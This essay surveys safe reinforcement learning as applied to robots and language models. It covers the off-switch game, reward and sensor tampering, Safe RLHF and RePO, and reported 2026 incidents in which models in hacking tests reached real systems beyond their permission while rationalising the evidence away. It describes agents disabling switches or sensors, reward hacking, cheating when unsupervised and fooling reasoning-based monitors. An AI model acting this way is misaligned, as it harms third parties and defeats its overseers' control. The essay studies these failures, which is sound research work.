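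Suppose the robot wants to clear a row of vases out of a corridor. It believes there is a 70% chance that this is worth 10 to the owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the owner knows the true value and stops the robot only when it is negative, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot's incentive to leave the switch working is the difference, 6. In general, for such an owner, it is

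Δ = min( E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·P(U < 0) )

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. The owner's decision is useful information, so the robot has no reason to prevent it.

The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 46%. If the robot is 98% sure that the action is good, it waits only if e is below about 4%. If it is certain, it waits only for an owner who never errs. An agent in an ordinary constrained problem is certain in this way, because it takes its reward function as given.

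Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't want obedience in every case, since a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. But extra uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that the owner is the robot's only source of information in the game. If there were others, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Turner and colleagues credit Ryan Carey with another objection, that the argument depends on a correct description of the possible human reward functions. A robot that has ruled out the true one can become confidently wrong and stop deferring.

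### Later proposals, and the case for a constraint

Attainable utility preservation doesn't need a model of human preferences. It penalises increases as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals, and if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, avoiding shutdown greatly increases that ability for almost any goal. The version that penalised only losses therefore failed the off-switch test. The version without simulation failed because it compared outcomes only one step ahead. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on and γ = 0.996, its penalty for disabling the switch was 1, while a comparison with shutdown would give 250. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising increases also discourages changes that people would welcome.

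*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that its proposed agent is *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction, in a broad range of universes beyond the toy ones in its simulations. The proof assumes that each universe meets a condition about preserving the agent's reward function, and it doesn't show whether a real workplace would meet that condition.

The 2025 paper with the three requirements treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. Its title refers to *non-Archimedean* utilities, in which no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another. If obeying the command had strict priority, no number of delivered parcels could justify jamming the button. But the robot would also have to stay where it was if rolling forward raised the chance of missing a command by even one in a billion.

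A designer could instead add a cost of 1 for jamming the button and set the limit at zero. This works for every method of jamming that the designer has thought of. To cover the rest, the cost could apply whenever someone presses the button and the robot keeps going. But a robot that hides from the technician also satisfies this limit, because nobody gets to press the button. The designer wants the robot to be very likely to stop if somebody tries to stop it, and the robot can influence whether anybody tries. More measurement helps with jammed buttons, but it doesn't remove the incentive to avoid people who might press them.

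### When the robot controls the measurement

Suppose the bumper sensor records collisions only while it has power. A cost limit then bounds only recorded collisions. With the sensor working, the robot's best policy averages about 43 parcels and 0.1 collisions per shift. If the robot disconnects the sensor, it can hurry all the time and average 60 parcels and 0.5 real collisions, with none recorded. A chance constraint, a CVaR limit and a ban on any recorded collision all permit disconnecting the sensor. The constraint also gives the robot its reason to do so, because without one it would hurry all the time anyway.

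*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same problem for rewards. It writes the reward the agent receives as R(Sₜ; Θₜ) and the intended reward as R(Sₜ; Θ\*), where Θₜ is the reward program at time t. The agent tampers with the reward function if it breaks the conditions under which the designers expect Θₜ to match Θ\*, for instance by rewriting the program or blocking a correction. It tampers with the *input* if it changes how the sensors relate to the world. Scanning a parcel's label without delivering the parcel is reward hacking but not tampering, because it changes neither the program nor the scanner.

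The paper's running example is a grid world where an agent should collect diamonds, but the initial reward program rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the program, but the agent can also change the reward settings itself. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything.

One remedy is to judge future states by the current reward program, so that at time k the agent maximises

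Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over t > k

Such an agent gains nothing from a later program that gives more reward, but its behaviour still depends on how it plans. If it foresees that a new program would change its own later actions, it has a reason to protect the old one, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though the current program will guide all its future actions, it neither seeks nor avoids the correction, and it collects diamonds once the user corrects the program. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of Sarsa may naturally plan in the first way and Q-learning in the second, the same division as for interruptions.

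They prove that the second kind of agent has no incentive to influence the program if the program affects the world only through the agent's actions and the reward depends only on the state of the world. The first condition could fail if, for example, the agent could change its program to convince others that it will cooperate.

In another approach, the agent treats the intended reward as unknown and learns about it from what the user does. The agent then has no incentive to falsify this evidence, but it may seek more, and Everitt and colleagues mention the risk that it forcefully interrogates the user. It may also ignore a valid correction if its assumptions about the user are wrong.

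One possible remedy for input tampering is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw sensor signal. An agent that has stuck pictures of diamonds over its camera lens can still believe that the goal area is empty. Similarly, a cost could count the collisions that the robot believes it caused, including those after it disconnected the bumper. The reward program must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is difficult if those beliefs are patterns of activity in a neural network.

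These results rule out certain incentives if their assumptions hold. They do not provide a tested algorithm or show how to specify a good reward.

A constraint against touching the bumper sensor needs a second sensor to detect violations, and the robot may be able to reach that one too. An action filter could keep the robot away from the wiring if the filter relied on equipment outside the robot's reach. That is probably enough for a delivery robot with wheels and a parcel tray. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they try to remove the incentive to tamper.

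### The grid worlds in 2026

In Çağatan and Zhao (2026), *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, language models play text versions of the 2017 worlds. The models see the grid and a list of actions, but no description of the goal, the rewards or the safety requirements.

The off-switch world shows how a good hidden score can mislead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, close to the maximum, but its written reasoning showed no understanding that it could be interrupted. The model mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, walked onto it, and concluded after being shut down that it must have picked the object up.

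Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the visible reward. In the absent-supervisor world, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. It may have learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent. According to the figures in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the shortcut earns 47 visible points without a supervisor, and the safe path earns 41. An agent that took the shortcut only then would average 44 visible and 29 hidden points, not far from the trained model's scores. This explanation is simpler than Çağatan and Zhao's, which is that the model explores poorly and settles on the shortcut before it discovers the safe path. Better exploration would not remove the gap between the visible and hidden scores, because taking the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent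 is the best policy under the visible reward.

In the boat race, exploration is a more plausible cause of the failure, because going back and forth earns no more than sailing round the track. Missing instructions also explain part of it. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48 without that instruction.

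## How far do these notions of safety carry over to language models?

A language model writes text one token at a time, so developers can train it as a reinforcement learning policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action simply adds its token to the text. Because the score usually comes only at the end, it is easier to treat the whole prompt x as the state and the whole answer y as a single action. A reward model R(x, y) scores helpfulness, and a cost model C(x, y) gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. The chatbot's task is then a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

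maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0

Some of the delivery robot's difficulties don't arise for a chatbot. The developer knows the dynamics exactly, and the chatbot can't get stuck because each question starts afresh. But no sensor detects a harmful answer the way a bumper detects a collision, so the cost has to come from human judgement.

### Safe RLHF step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a single reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harm. One round of their method had five steps:

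1. The current language model wrote three to six answers to each prompt.
2. Paid workers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asked how to commit a crime, a detailed answer could win the first ranking and a refusal the second.
3. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. It estimated the probability that people prefer answer y to y′ as σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
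4. A cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, with the more harmful answer scoring higher. Rankings determine only the differences between scores, so the safety marks were needed to put the boundary between harmful and harmless at zero.
5. A Lagrangian method trained the language model to raise the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit.

Dai and colleagues started from a stricter requirement, C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every answer. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the expected value, E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0, where the designer chooses the margin d.

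"Safe RLHF" fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small open model of the time, in three rounds. On the paper's test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. The paper also tested seven fixed weights for the cost penalty, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and safety as well as the adjustable multiplier. Workers agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, but on only 62% when they had to give one overall preference. This modestly supports Ray and colleagues' view that separate signals make feedback easier to learn from.

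The cost model was less reliable than these results might suggest. It classified 96% of test answers correctly in the first round, but about 85% in the next two, after researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. *Safe RLHF* covered only single questions and answers, not longer conversations. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out, the method also gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average constraint.

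### How harmless answers pay for harmful ones

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers. Ninety are harmless, with a cost of −1 each, and ten are harmful, with a cost of +5 each. The average cost is (−90 + 50)/100 = −0.4, so the chatbot meets a limit of 0 even though ten answers are harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this *safety compensation*.

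Negative costs make the averaging problem worse than it was for the delivery robot. The robot's costs were never negative, so the limit on their average also capped the chance of a collision. With negative costs, that cap no longer holds. For example, if the average cost must be at most zero, and harmless answers score −1 and harmful ones +5, up to a sixth of answers can be harmful. If harmless answers score −10 instead, up to two-thirds can be harmful.

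A margin doesn't solve the problem. With d = 1, the average has to be −1 or lower, so the chatbot above fails. It can pass by giving fewer harmful answers, but also by making its harmless ones more cautious. If the cost of each harmless answer falls to −2, the average is −1.3 and the chatbot passes with all ten harmful answers unchanged. It could then refuse innocent questions and still answer some dangerous ones.

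Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, returns to the stricter requirement that every answer cost at most 0. It penalises

E[max(C(x, y), 0)]

In the example, this is 10 × 5/100 = 0.5, however low the cost of the other 90 answers. It is the expected excess over a budget of zero for each answer, the same kind of quantity that Moghimi and Ávila Pires limited for a simulated car. In each batch, RePO trains on the harmless answers for helpfulness alone and subtracts a penalty of λ times the cost for the harmful ones. λ rises whenever a batch contains a harmful answer, up to a maximum set by the designer, and never falls. A Lagrangian multiplier, by contrast, falls when the average cost is below the limit.

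Peng and colleagues prove that an exact version of this problem is equivalent to the strict constraint. The practical algorithm works from samples and caps λ, so it discourages harmful answers without ruling them out.

The experiments on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B compared the method with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which learns directly from preference data without a reinforcement learning loop. Helpfulness was measured as the change in the reward model's average score relative to the starting model.

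| Model and training | Helpfulness | Average cost | Harmless, by cost model | Harmless, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
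| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

Llama3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost far below zero, but the same cost model classified 23% of its answers as harmful. The low costs of its other answers offset the harmful ones in the average.

RePO still depends on that cost model, which was used both to train the language models and to score them in the third and fourth columns. GPT-4 classed far fewer answers as harmless than the cost model did. Most of the prompts in the GPT-4 evaluation came from other test sets, so the gap doesn't directly measure the cost model's errors. Those errors matter for RePO in particular because, if the cost model gives a harmful answer a score of −1, RePO puts it with the harmless answers and trains the language model to make it more helpful.

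### Constraints in plain language

People usually state rules for a chatbot in words, such as "do not reveal private data". In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) try to learn such constraints from good and bad examples. In a text adventure, picking up a key might be a good example and drinking poison a bad one. Their method infers a reward function and several cost functions from the examples, then trains a policy with a modified version of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO).

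One argument is that constrained training reduces reward hacking, because it penalises any attempt to gain reward by breaking a constraint. This helps only with hacks that break a constraint the agent has learned. The argument was tested on a small text-based navigation task with danger zones that moved, which is very different from open conversation. The agent broke fewer constraints after the change, and a small language model that used the learned constraints broke none.

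*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* has a language model write its own safety rules. The model plays several episodes of a grid world and receives a one-bit warning whenever an action is dangerous. It then writes rules to follow in its next attempts, while its weights stay fixed. In the world where pushing a box into a corner is irreversible, the model worked out that entering certain cells from the north is dangerous. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings in the last round was zero in all five worlds. Reflecting on reward alone, without the warnings, could make results worse. In the boat race, Claude's median hidden score was 20 with a fixed prompt and −10 after this kind of reflection.

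The warnings came from the hidden performance function, so someone had already specified what was dangerous. When half of all safe steps also triggered a warning, hidden scores fell by 15% on average, and by 59% in the absent-supervisor world. The experiments didn't include dangerous steps that triggered no warning, which are a more worrying error in a cost function than false warnings.

### What clipping and closeness penalties secure

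Most RLHF methods also limit how much training changes the model, in two ways. One is clipping, PPO's restriction on changes in action probabilities, which Safe RLHF and RePO both use. In a language model, clipping applies to each token separately. If an update raises the probability of each token in a 100-token answer by 20%, PPO's usual limit, the whole answer becomes 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, times as likely. A harmful answer with a probability of one in a billion would go to about 8%.

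The other is the penalty on KL divergence from a fixed reference model. Because it averages over prompts, it can stay small despite large changes in rare cases. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks for help with something dangerous, and training raises the model's rate of helping from 0.1% to 100%. If we count only whether the model helps, the divergence is 6.9 on that prompt but 0.007 on average.

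Chua and colleagues add that reward hacking can occur despite the penalty, because a reward model may respond to tone or length instead of what people meant. The reference model can also be unsafe. Before safety training, the cost model classified Alpaca-7B's answers to 56% of prompts as harmful, so a model that stayed very close to it would have kept giving harmful answers.

### When the model can act

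Language models increasingly work as agents that search the web, run programs and change files, so their actions alter a state outside the conversation and a mistake can affect everything that follows. *RUBAS* (2026) judges the whole sequence of tool calls, including whether the agent used unauthorised tools, as well as the text of its replies. It then combines its safety and task-completion scores into a single reward, the approach that Ray and colleagues reject.

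*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a position paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that AI agents fit reinforcement learning's definition of its task because they pursue long-term objectives, take actions with delayed consequences, and receive observations and feedback before acting again. The paper concludes that their current failures are instances of problems the field has studied for decades, and that the field's safety literature offers tools to diagnose and address them. Çağatan and Zhao's grid-world experiments provide some support for the diagnosis. GPT-5-Mini, playing the boat race from a text description, went back and forth between two cells to collect reward, just as the agents of 2017 had.

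### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which allows a harder test of the argument. The four incidents happened during tests of hacking skill, in which a model has to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and they got into real systems unrelated to the tests. None of the instructions specified which systems were in scope.

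Anthropic found two faults, recklessness (a willingness to risk harm to finish the task) and biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. When separate copies of the model saw that evidence piece by piece, they classed 79% of it as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly classed the evidence that way in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

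Familiar problems in reinforcement learning may help explain these findings. Much of the models' training takes place in simulations, where "this isn't real" is usually true, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias them towards that conclusion when they are unsure. The problem resembles that of the robot that learned to avoid yellow vests, because the training data do not distinguish a model that is careful with real systems from one that assumes there are none. Reward hacking may also contribute. When Anthropic simulated a related attack that had involved another company's model, none of Anthropic's production models carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit faulty rewards did so in 38% of runs.

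Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning in 2% to 4% of training episodes, but the rate didn't rise as reinforcement learning went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause. Most of the formal definitions assume that an agent's beliefs don't depend on its goals, but Mythos 5's stated beliefs seemed to shift to suit its plan.

Changing the training helped. Anthropic had designed some tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model for giving up. It left these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and a version trained with a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8. In a simulated test similar to the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs,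 compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. Those two did so only when they correctly described the situation as simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

### Would any of the definitions have excluded this behaviour?

A limit on expected cost would probably have allowed these intrusions. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 test transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, so a limit of one intrusion per 10,000 runs would have permitted all six. A ban on any intrusion would exclude them, but only if the cost function could detect an intrusion. A cost model for chatbot answers scores text, whereas the harm a command does in these tests depends on whether it runs on the exercise's own machines or someone else's.

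A cost model that is given the agent's reasoning may also fail to penalize actions that the reasoning tries to justify. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. It flagged about half when it was given only the actions and their results.

Reversible exploration has a similar weakness. Nobody can undo the copying of private data, so a suitable definition of "home" would forbid it. But Moldovan and Abbeel use the agent's own beliefs to calculate the chance of getting back, so an agent that believes nothing is real would not count the copying as irreversible. Asking for help, as in the method of Plaut and colleagues, looks more promising. In one incident, the model tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. When Anthropic replayed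 another incident and gave the model a working way to give up, the model always took it within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone.

Convergent value estimates and bounds on policy updates don't restrict which systems an agent enters. Safe interruptibility doesn't either, because a model can accept every interruption and still do harm until somebody interrupts it.

An action filter is the method most likely to have helped. If it had blocked every connection to a machine outside the exercise, the model's beliefs would not have mattered, and Anthropic thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The plan included isolation, but the configuration error removed it. A valid proof about the planned network would therefore not have applied to the real one.

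Filters that judge each action are less certain to work. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents through a classifier it uses to check coding agents. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% in a second incident, but only 7% in the third, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic's newer monitors, built to detect escapes from a test environment, caught the behaviour reliably. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) also supports checks outside the model. It describes agents that first refuse an unsafe request and later carry it out, without any attacker. In a simulation on recorded failures, simple fixed rules would have caught every such case before the agent acted.

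The property most directly at stake was whether the model had permission to act. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) calls this *authorisation alignment* and separates it from avoiding harm, since an agent can exceed its permission without hurting anyone. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed parts of that run, some with small changes. The model acted against the target in about 69% of replays without changes and 67% of those with extra evidence that the company was real. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, mostly read-only actions, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

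A definition based on permission would therefore have excluded the behaviour, provided that somebody stated what was permitted and the model kept to it. Mythos 5 kept to it only briefly. It stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it had read, but in 40% after three more turns of its own activity.
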